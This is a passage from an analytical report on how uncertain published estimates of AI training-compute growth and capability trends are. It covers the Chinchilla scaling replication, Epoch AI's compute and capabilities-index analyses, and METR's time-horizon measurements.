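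Excluding outliers can matter just as much when the sample is small. Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 7.5 months for the record-setting models since 2016, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in their table but one year in their text. Including the two models thus lengthens the doubling time by either one month or more than four. The table also gives an interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months for a median of 7.6, which must be a misprint. The matching slope interval implies an upper end of between 10 and 14 months.

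The shape of the curve matters most for forecasts. A straight line with a slope of 0.6 OOM per year and a curve whose slope falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 both rise by 2.4 OOM over four years. They are never more than 0.2 OOM apart, so it would be hard to tell them apart using models with a scatter of 1 OOM. After another four years, the curve's slope has fallen to zero and the two forecasts differ by a factor of 40.

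### Combining several analyses

The simplest way to account for these choices is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the fit with each reasonable start date, outlier rule and curve, and publishes all the results. The more the results differ, the more uncertainty these choices add to the trend.

A multi-model analysis goes further and combines the results into one interval. Each analysis gets a weight w, for example based on how well it predicts models left out of the fit, and the weights add up to 1. The combined variance is

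V = Σ wᵢ × (SEᵢ² + (bᵢ − b̄)²)

where b̄ is the weighted average slope. As in multiple imputation, V adds the variance within each fit to the variance between fits.

For example, three equally weighted analyses might give slopes of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75 OOM a year, each with a standard error of 0.06. The middle one alone would give growth of 3.0 to 5.2 times a year. For the combination,

V = 0.0036 + 0.0150 = 0.0186

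so the standard error is 0.14 and the interval is 2.2 to 7.4 times. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from disagreement between the analyses, which the interval from any one of them would have left out.

The combined interval still depends on which analyses go into it. Ten near-copies of one model would outweigh a single different one, and combining the analyses would not remove an error they all share, such as missing compute figures for frontier AI models.

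### The Chinchilla replication

A software problem can also make intervals wrong, even in a very influential paper. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training data. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla.

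One of their three methods fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data. From the two exponents follows

a = β / (α + β)

which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. If a is 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow equally.

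The first two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49, and the formula gave 0.46. To get an interval, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the data, and took the 10th to 90th percentiles, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Chinchilla Scaling* without access to the original data. The original paper's figures are vector graphics, which store the coordinates of every point. Each point's position in one figure gave a training run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five outliers, which had unusually little training data for their model size.

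Their estimate of a was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. An 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the original. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the original would take 50² = 2,500 times as much data:

240 × 2,500 = 600,000 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500 runs. The figure of 600,000 is sensitive to rounding. If the original interval was 0.002 wide, which its three decimal places allow, about 130,000 runs would have been enough, but that is still hundreds of times more than they probably had.

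After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original lead authors, explained the cause. The fitting software adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps seem to bring too little improvement. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. That does not change which parameters are best, but it makes every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early, both in the original fit and in every resample. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the results looked almost identical.

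In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) recovered 115 runs from another of the paper's figures. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting the fit to each resample from the finished fit instead of fitting each resample independently.

| | Runs | Estimate of a | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
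| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 | 0.51 | about 0.05 |
| Sun and Xiao | 115 | about 0.50 | about 0.045 |

The two later estimates confirm each other's reading of the figures, but they use the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence about language models. Researchers can avoid the original mistake by refitting each resample properly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, describes 200 resamples, each fitted from scratch, usually from eight random starting points.

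The main advice still held after the correction, which brought the third method into line with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it also held up under other changes to the analysis. The faulty fit had implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The new fit implies about 20, but for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found anything from 4 to 40 compatible with the data. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model could therefore have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

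The paper also introduced an error by rounding β to 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference changes the data term of the formula by 13%. Other researchers had reused the published parameters, and Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that might need revision, including Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

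Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reported that the model sizes the replication recovered from the figure were off by about 10%. That check assumed that a dashed line labelled "40B" marked exactly 40 billion parameters. Another panel of the figure gives the line's value as 39.554 billion, which is enough to explain the difference. The replication's axis coordinates imply almost the same value, so the replication seems to have read the axis correctly.

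The disagreement is still a useful example of systematic error. A 1% difference in the position of one line changed the smallest model sizes by nearly 10%. Refitting the formula with the other reading moved α from 0.35 to 0.33, but its standard error was 0.02 with both readings, so the intervals could not be used to tell which reading was right.

Some uncertainty remains in such a fit even with better software. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure for the same formula to four published datasets. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each dataset. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another.

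Part of that disagreement came from imperfect fitting, since the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves for an artificial dataset that were both within 1% of the best possible fit and still differed by a factor of 75. With a few dozen data points, a 1% difference in fit is far too small to rule out either curve.

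## Published estimates of compute growth, from 15 models to hundreds

Amodei and Hernandez estimated from only 15 models that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added seven newer models and found less than one doubling in three years. Larger datasets then gave doubling times close to six months.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
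|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez (2018) | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov (2021) | 7 added | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 98 | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 333 | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 times |

The estimates settled down as the datasets grew, but the period each analysis covered seems to have mattered more than the number of models.

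### The first 22 models

Amodei and Hernandez's rate depends heavily on the two ends of their chart. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. That is 18.2 doublings in just under 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so these two models alone give almost the same doubling time as all 15. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the first version of the post, in which Amodei and Hernandez gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and noted that doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

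By April 2021, Lyzhov could find no training run much larger than AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used about 1.5 times as much compute. That growth, over 31 months, implies a doubling time of about four and a half years. But if the AlphaGo Zero figure was double the true value, the doubling time was 20 months, and if it was half the true value, compute had fallen. With errors that large possible, two models were too few to measure how much growth had slowed. The shortfall against the 2018 trend was much clearer. Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend would take a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

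Readers of Lyzhov's post also disputed the compute figure for one of the added points, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. Lyzhov had calculated 2e23 FLOP. One commenter lowered this to 6e22, because Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them. Another pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4e24, which had suggested that compute was still roughly following the old trend. That estimate was based on 600 agents training for 14 days. Lyzhov assumed 12 agents training for 44 days, and thought the higher figure came from misreading an unclear blog post. The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 40. Epoch AI now lists 1.1e23.

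### A longer period or a larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero to find out why their doubling time was longer than the 2018 estimate. Across the 31 models up to December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, nearly the same rate as for the original 15. The doubling time rose to 5.7 months only when they added the later models.

This doesn't prove that growth slowed, because the interval for the 31 models includes both 3.4 and 5.7 months.

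Sevilla and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they argue that separating out the largest models would also be enough to explain the difference. For the 24 ordinary models in the 2012–2017 period, the doubling time was 4.5 months, which closes less than half the gap between 3.7 and 5.7 months. However, the interval, 3.2 to 7.8 months, is too wide to settle the question.

### One trend or two

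The same data can be read as one trend or two. If there was one trend, compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the two-trend reading, in which companies began to train a separate class of very large models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. In this reading, the compute used for ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months, while the compute used for the large ones doubled about every ten.

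Sevilla and colleagues give two reasons: the fast single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017, and companies had started to spend far more on a few projects. They cite cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures suggest unusual spending, but they can't all be right if the costs were counted the same way. GPT-3 used 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, so the price per operation would have had to fall 11-fold in under three years. Sevilla and colleagues call the estimates rough and say it is hard to judge without inside knowledge whether these projects were a different category.

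They also point out that the trend in ordinary models continues smoothly across 2016. The line for 2010–2016 ends at about 3e18 FLOP, and the line for later ordinary models starts at the same level. But this depends on the date of the split. If the split is at AlphaZero instead, the line for ordinary models ends at 1e20 and restarts at 2e19, five times lower. With the large models included, the drop is about 20-fold, so separating them removes only part of the break.

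The slope of the large-scale trend is especially uncertain. In the main results, 16 models give a doubling time of 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. With 19 models, the interval's upper limit is above two years. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several causes for slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and limited budgets, but they say the slower growth could be noise.

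The two trends could not both have continued for long, because the gap between them was closing. In 2016, the large-scale line was more than 1,000 times higher than the ordinary one, but by early 2022 it was only 30 times higher. At the fitted rates, the lines would meet around 2027, and ordinary models would then overtake the models that the analysis classes as exceptionally large.

### From 98 compute estimates to 333

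By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 two years earlier. Compute grew by an estimated factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The interval for the 2022 estimate, converted to the same 90% level, was about 3.9 to 5.2. If the new models had scattered around the trend line as much as the old ones, the interval would have narrowed to about 3.8 to 4.4. The larger dataset probably mixes more kinds of model, which keeps the interval from narrowing as much.

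Epoch AI also fitted a line to the models released since February 2022 and estimated that compute grew 4.4 times a year. It took this as a sign that the trend had held, but the interval around the estimate runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. Compute could have been doubling every 20 months or every 3.4 months, so the 27 months of new data were not enough to rule out even the 2018 estimate.

The estimate became even less certain when Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change once. The recent rate for notable models was then 5.6 times a year, with an interval of 3.9 to 107,494. In some bootstrap samples, the change came as late as October 2023, which left about seven months of data for estimating the later rate.

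Training compute for models in the top 10 by compute at their release grew by a factor of 5.3 a year (4.9 to 5.7), faster than for notable models in general. The exact cut-off makes little difference, since every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave between 5.15 and 5.44. The type of rule matters much more. The Z-score rule from 2022, which picks models far above the average for their time, gives a factor of 3.7 a year (3.4 to 4.0) on the same database. The two intervals do not overlap, although both rules aim to select the largest models.

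Compute growth among the top 10 models also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that developers had previously used little of the compute available to them, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it, but that training runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on two models.

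### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raises R² from 0.66 to 0.93 for Sevilla and colleagues' record-setting models since 2016. Epoch AI also left these two models out of its preferred frontier estimate, because most of their compute went to simulating games. The next table shows yearly compute growth in the top 10 models after the change around 2018, with 90% intervals.

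| Data | Slope changes, line stays connected | Slope changes and line may jump |
|---|---|---|
| With the two programs | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.4 times (3.7 to 5.3) |
| Without them | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 4.8 times (3.8 to 6.0) |

Over five years, growth of 4.8 times a year produces more than six times as much compute as growth of 3.3 times a year. A single straight line fitted from 2010 to 2024 gives growth of 5.3 times a year with or without the two programs. Because they fall near the middle of the period, they raise the line but barely change its slope. If the trend is instead split at a break, they strongly affect the slopes on either side.

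Epoch AI's text describes 3.3 times a year as the best fit with the two programs included, but its appendix contradicts this. The version with a jump gives 4.4 times a year and scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

The compute figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master have since changed greatly. Amodei and Hernandez's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.5e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5e20, and 3.4e20 for AlphaGo Master. The new figures probably leave out the simulated games. Neither program would now set a compute record, because the table lists 6.6e21 for GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016.

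These values remove most of the stall that Lyzhov described. The record rises 47-fold between GNMT and GPT-3, doubling every 7.9 months instead of every four and a half years. Growth is still slower than between AlexNet and GNMT, when the record doubled every 3.5 months.

GNMT's compute is also uncertain. Amodei and Hernandez estimated it by scaling up their figure for a smaller version of the system. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed through it once instead of ten times, so the right multiplier was between 10 and 100. They used the geometric mean, about 32. A multiplier of 10 would put the doubling time from GNMT to GPT-3 at 6.2 months, and a multiplier of 100 would put it at 11.5 months.

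### Frontier language models since 2020

Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with an interval of 7.4 to 12.2. Much of this growth was catch-up, because early language models were small compared with the largest models in other fields. After language models caught up around mid-2020, compute for the ten largest grew by a factor of about 5.0 a year. Epoch AI gives an interval of 3.1 to 7.3 for this rate, but labels it as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

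The compute used for individual companies' top models grew at similar rates, though the intervals are wide. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5.3 times a year for OpenAI (2.5 to 10.2), 4.9 for Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1 for Meta (4.8 to 10.1). Counting only OpenAI's five main GPT models gives 10.9 times a year (4.0 to 62.6), so someone who knows only those models could get a rate about twice as high as the one for all of OpenAI's top models.

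Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts compute growth for frontier language models since 2020 at about 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on the top 5 models, and Epoch AI's July 2026 summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

The series can include xAI's Grok 3, which in February 2025 became the first model in the database above 1e26 FLOP, and Grok 4, released that July and still the largest known run. It can't include the closed frontier models of 2026 because they have no published compute estimates, but newer open models can enter if they use enough compute to rank in the top 5. The "since 2020" figure therefore mainly measures growth up to mid-2025 and might not reflect later changes at the frontier. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run rose about 1,600-fold, or by a factor of 4.2 per year.

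### Which rates held up

The growth estimate for notable models since 2010 has been the most stable. It was 4.4 times a year in 2022 and 4.1 in 2024, and Epoch AI's current page gives 4.4 again. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar rate, 4.6, for its forecast. Each new dataset reuses much of the previous one, so these results are not independent. Missing compute figures could also affect all of them. In 2023, for example, only 44 of 70 notable models had a compute estimate.

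Estimates for the years before deep learning also agree, despite very small samples. OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years for 1959–2012. Sevilla and colleagues estimated 21.3 months, with an interval of 17.0 to 29.3 months, from 19 models published between 1952 and 2010. Nineteen models are enough for a usable rate because they span almost six decades.

Extending the older rates to a later model gives a more independent test. Training GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 5e25 for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. The next table starts from GPT-3 and applies rates fitted only to pre-2023 models.

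| Rate | Predicted compute for December 2023 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 3.4-month doubling | 1.7e27 | 33 times too high |
| Lyzhov, two-year doubling | 1.0e24 | 49 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 5.8e24 | 9 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models since 2010 | 5.6e25 | 1.1 times too high |
| Epoch AI, notable models up to June 2020 | 1.8e25 | 2.8 times too low |
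| Epoch AI, top 10 up to June 2020 | 2.7e26 | 5 times too high |

The rate fitted to all models over twelve years came closest. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the test uses only one starting model and one final model, and the estimate for Gemini Ultra could be off by a factor of 2 or 3. These uncertainties are too small to explain the errors in the rates based on a few large models or a few years.

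The top-10 rate failed for a different reason, which is that growth slowed. A decade of data had given a precise estimate of 6.9 times a year, with an interval of 5.9 to 8.0, but compute grew only 4.3 times a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Estimates of frontier growth have been much less stable than estimates of the long-run rate for notable models, because they depend more on single models and because the frontier's growth rate seems to have changed.

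### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. It fitted separate trends to chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the training run for the top 10 models.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
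| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The shares use logarithms, because the three factors multiply. For the number of chips, the share is

ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.41

Multiplying the three growth rates gives a factor of 3.6 a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI found for training compute directly. The rates differ because each quantity is missing for different models, so the three trends come from different samples. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, and multiplied the figures for each model before fitting a trend, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, which is not statistically significantly different from 4.2.

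Epoch AI left utilization out of the breakdown because it had so few estimates. Utilization would have accounted for 7% of the growth, with an interval of 0% to 12%. Leaving out a factor this small and poorly measured is reasonable, although it makes the other three shares slightly too large.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the top 5 and the top 15 and found no statistically significant differences. The number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth in the top 5 and 40% in the top 10, so the order of the factors is more reliable than the exact percentages. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, the largest change from any start year tested.

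The breakdown matters for forecasts because training time cannot keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. At the current rate, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. To keep compute growing 5 times a year, developers would have to add chips faster, by expanding their clusters more quickly or spreading a run across several of them.

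## Measuring capability over time from scattered benchmark scores

Measuring how fast models improve is harder than measuring the compute used to train them, because no benchmark stays useful for long. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, and a hard new benchmark can't distinguish between older models. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

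Measuring a long trend requires combining scores from many benchmarks, but most models have been tested on only a few of them. Ho and colleagues used a dataset with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table would contain 6,802 scores, but theirs has 1,324, so 81% of the cells are empty.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

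score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This S-curve is the same kind that Epoch AI uses to estimate undisclosed compute, but it relates benchmark scores to capability instead of compute. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

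The method resembles item response theory, a statistical framework for comparing people who answered different test questions. Ho and colleagues apply the method to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions often aren't available. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

Ho and colleagues estimate C, D and α by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

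That leaves 253 values to estimate (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two fixed ones), or about five scores for each.

### Joining two benchmarks

Suppose four invented models have each taken an easy test, a hard test, or both. The easy test is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
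| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | not taken | 88% | 3 |

Solving the equation for capability gives

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

On the easy test, this puts model A at 0, model B at 1 and model C at 2. Model C scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model B is one unit below that difficulty and scored 12%, which requires a slope of 2. Model D scored 88% on the hard test, which puts it at 2 + 2/2 = 3.

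Models A and D are now on one scale although they share no test. But model D's position depends entirely on models B and C. If model C had scored 91% on the easy test instead of 88%, the hard test's estimated difficulty would be higher, its curve would be shallower, and model D would be at 3.6. If model C had scored 85%, model D would be at 2.5. A 3-point error in one model's score can therefore move a different model by half a unit or more.

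### What can go wrong with the joined scale

More overlap reduces this kind of error, so Ho and colleagues leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed the rule, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

Scores near either end of the curve cause problems here, as they do for estimates of compute. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. The curve also runs from 0% to 100%, with no allowance for guessing or faulty questions. A model that scores 25% on a four-option test by guessing therefore appears to have some of the skill being tested.

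Selective reporting could inflate capability estimates. A developer may publish only the scores that flatter its model, and the method would treat the missing scores as tests nobody had run. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had reported with benchmarks that none of them had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

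This is reassuring, but the test is weak. It used only nine or ten benchmarks on each side, all from 2024 or later. It also can't show whether a developer withheld a bad score on a benchmark that it or another developer had reported before.

A single capability score also hides differences between skills. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall score predicts, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards coding, the models that are best at coding will seem to gain general capability.

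Still, the single number predicts most scores fairly well. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variance on average.

Ho and colleagues also varied the method to check whether the trend held. In their main analysis, which covers models from 2023 onward, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67).

| Change to the method | Result |
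|---|---|
| Drop some of the benchmarks at random, 100 times | median of 0.54 units a year, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Use a different benchmark as the anchor | very small changes in capability |
| Replace the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | almost the same fit (R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864) |
| Include models from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.46 |

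The choice of period affects the estimated growth rate most. Ho and colleagues describe the findings as similar overall when older models are included, but the growth rate is about a quarter lower. If progress had sped up, we would expect a slower rate over a longer period, though the older data are also much sparser.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 ECI points. By June 2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks.

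Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports fitted slopes for the best score of 8.34 points a year before April 2024 and 15.46 points a year afterwards. These slopes imply an acceleration of 85%, but the summary gives 90%.

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but estimated the trend using only the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to those 17, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend and keeping the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024.

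Six of the 17 models came out before that date and 11 after it. Four of those six (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) came out within 14 weeks ending in March 2022, and only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus set records in the following two years. If we leave out the three oldest models and keep the bend where it is, the early slope falls to about 4.5 points a year and the later one becomes 16, so the acceleration is 3.6-fold instead of 1.85-fold. The later slope is therefore fairly well determined, but the estimated acceleration depends heavily on a few models from the winter of 2021–22.

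Epoch AI's own 90% intervals, from resampling the full dataset, show the same imbalance:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two criteria that penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. It also did better than the straight line in 80–90% of 2,000 resamples of the 17 records. That figure probably overstates the support, because a resample of 17 typically contains only about 11 different models, and a line with a movable bend can follow a few points too closely.

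Ho and colleagues had run a similar test and also found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they were looking for. On artificial data with no acceleration, their procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time, so they advise combining it with other evidence.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of those, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the date of the break. The method may explain the mismatch, because it fits two connected lines, which can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best fit may bend several months earlier so that the line reaches the higher level by then.

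In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, allowing for a jump between the two groups. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. It then rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The lines are based on 13 and 10 models.

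### How far the scores move

Every new score can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the estimated capability of every model tested on it. ECI values published at different times therefore differ even for old models. The next table compares the values in the analysis that ended in December 2025 with those of 1 September 2026.

| Model | December 2025 data | September 2026 data | Change |
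|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama 2-7B | 94.5 | 98.4 | +3.9 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 | +11.1 |

The estimates changed partly because the earlier analysis admitted older models with fewer benchmark scores. Estimates for the record-setting models changed by little more than a point, or about a month of progress. Those for weak models changed much more, partly because weak models are far from the two models that fix the scale. A trend through the best models is therefore much more reliable than one through all models.

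Small shifts in scores can still change which models set records. Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier data, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the later data.

Wrong dates can cause larger errors. The earlier table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points in May 2024, which made it one of the 11 records after the break. The later table lists the May version with 127.2 points and a September version with 132.7, so the first analysis apparently gave the September model's score to the May release. With the correct date, Gemini 1.5 Pro sets no record and Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes its place. Refitting the lines with this correction and the same break gives slopes of 8.0 before the break and 15.9 after it, so the error didn't create the acceleration.

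The newer data also allow a test of the December trend. The highest score on 1 September 2026 was 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Extending Epoch AI's bent line to that date gives 162.9. A single straight line through the same 17 models rises by 10.9 points a year and gives 156.9. The faster rate held for another half year, on models not used in the fit. This is better evidence than the Bayes factor, although it doesn't show how slow progress was before 2024.

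### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by running models on its own set of tasks instead of collecting other people's scores. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon. METR fits an S-curve to the model's chance of success on a task against the time a human expert takes to do it. The horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish them much faster.

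The curve plays the same role as the one in the ECI, but it uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty. METR doesn't have to infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models that happened to take it, and it doesn't depend on which scores developers publish. However, its sample is small because each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. METR skips some releases and says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

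METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for a new version of the task set, released in January. The doubling time depends strongly on the starting year:

| Models released since | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) | Yearly growth with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day one. The new data include only 11 models that were the best at their release, and fewer of those date from 2024 or later. METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models in the old version, and it used the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the 196-day estimate.

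METR's estimated trend became steeper when it changed its set of tasks, removing 15 and adding 73 for a total of 228. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the later models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shrank by about 20%. METR describes this as progress looking 20% faster, but the number of doublings a year rose by 26%.

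METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The ordinary intervals don't account for this difference, because they are calculated as if any new tasks would come from the same mix.

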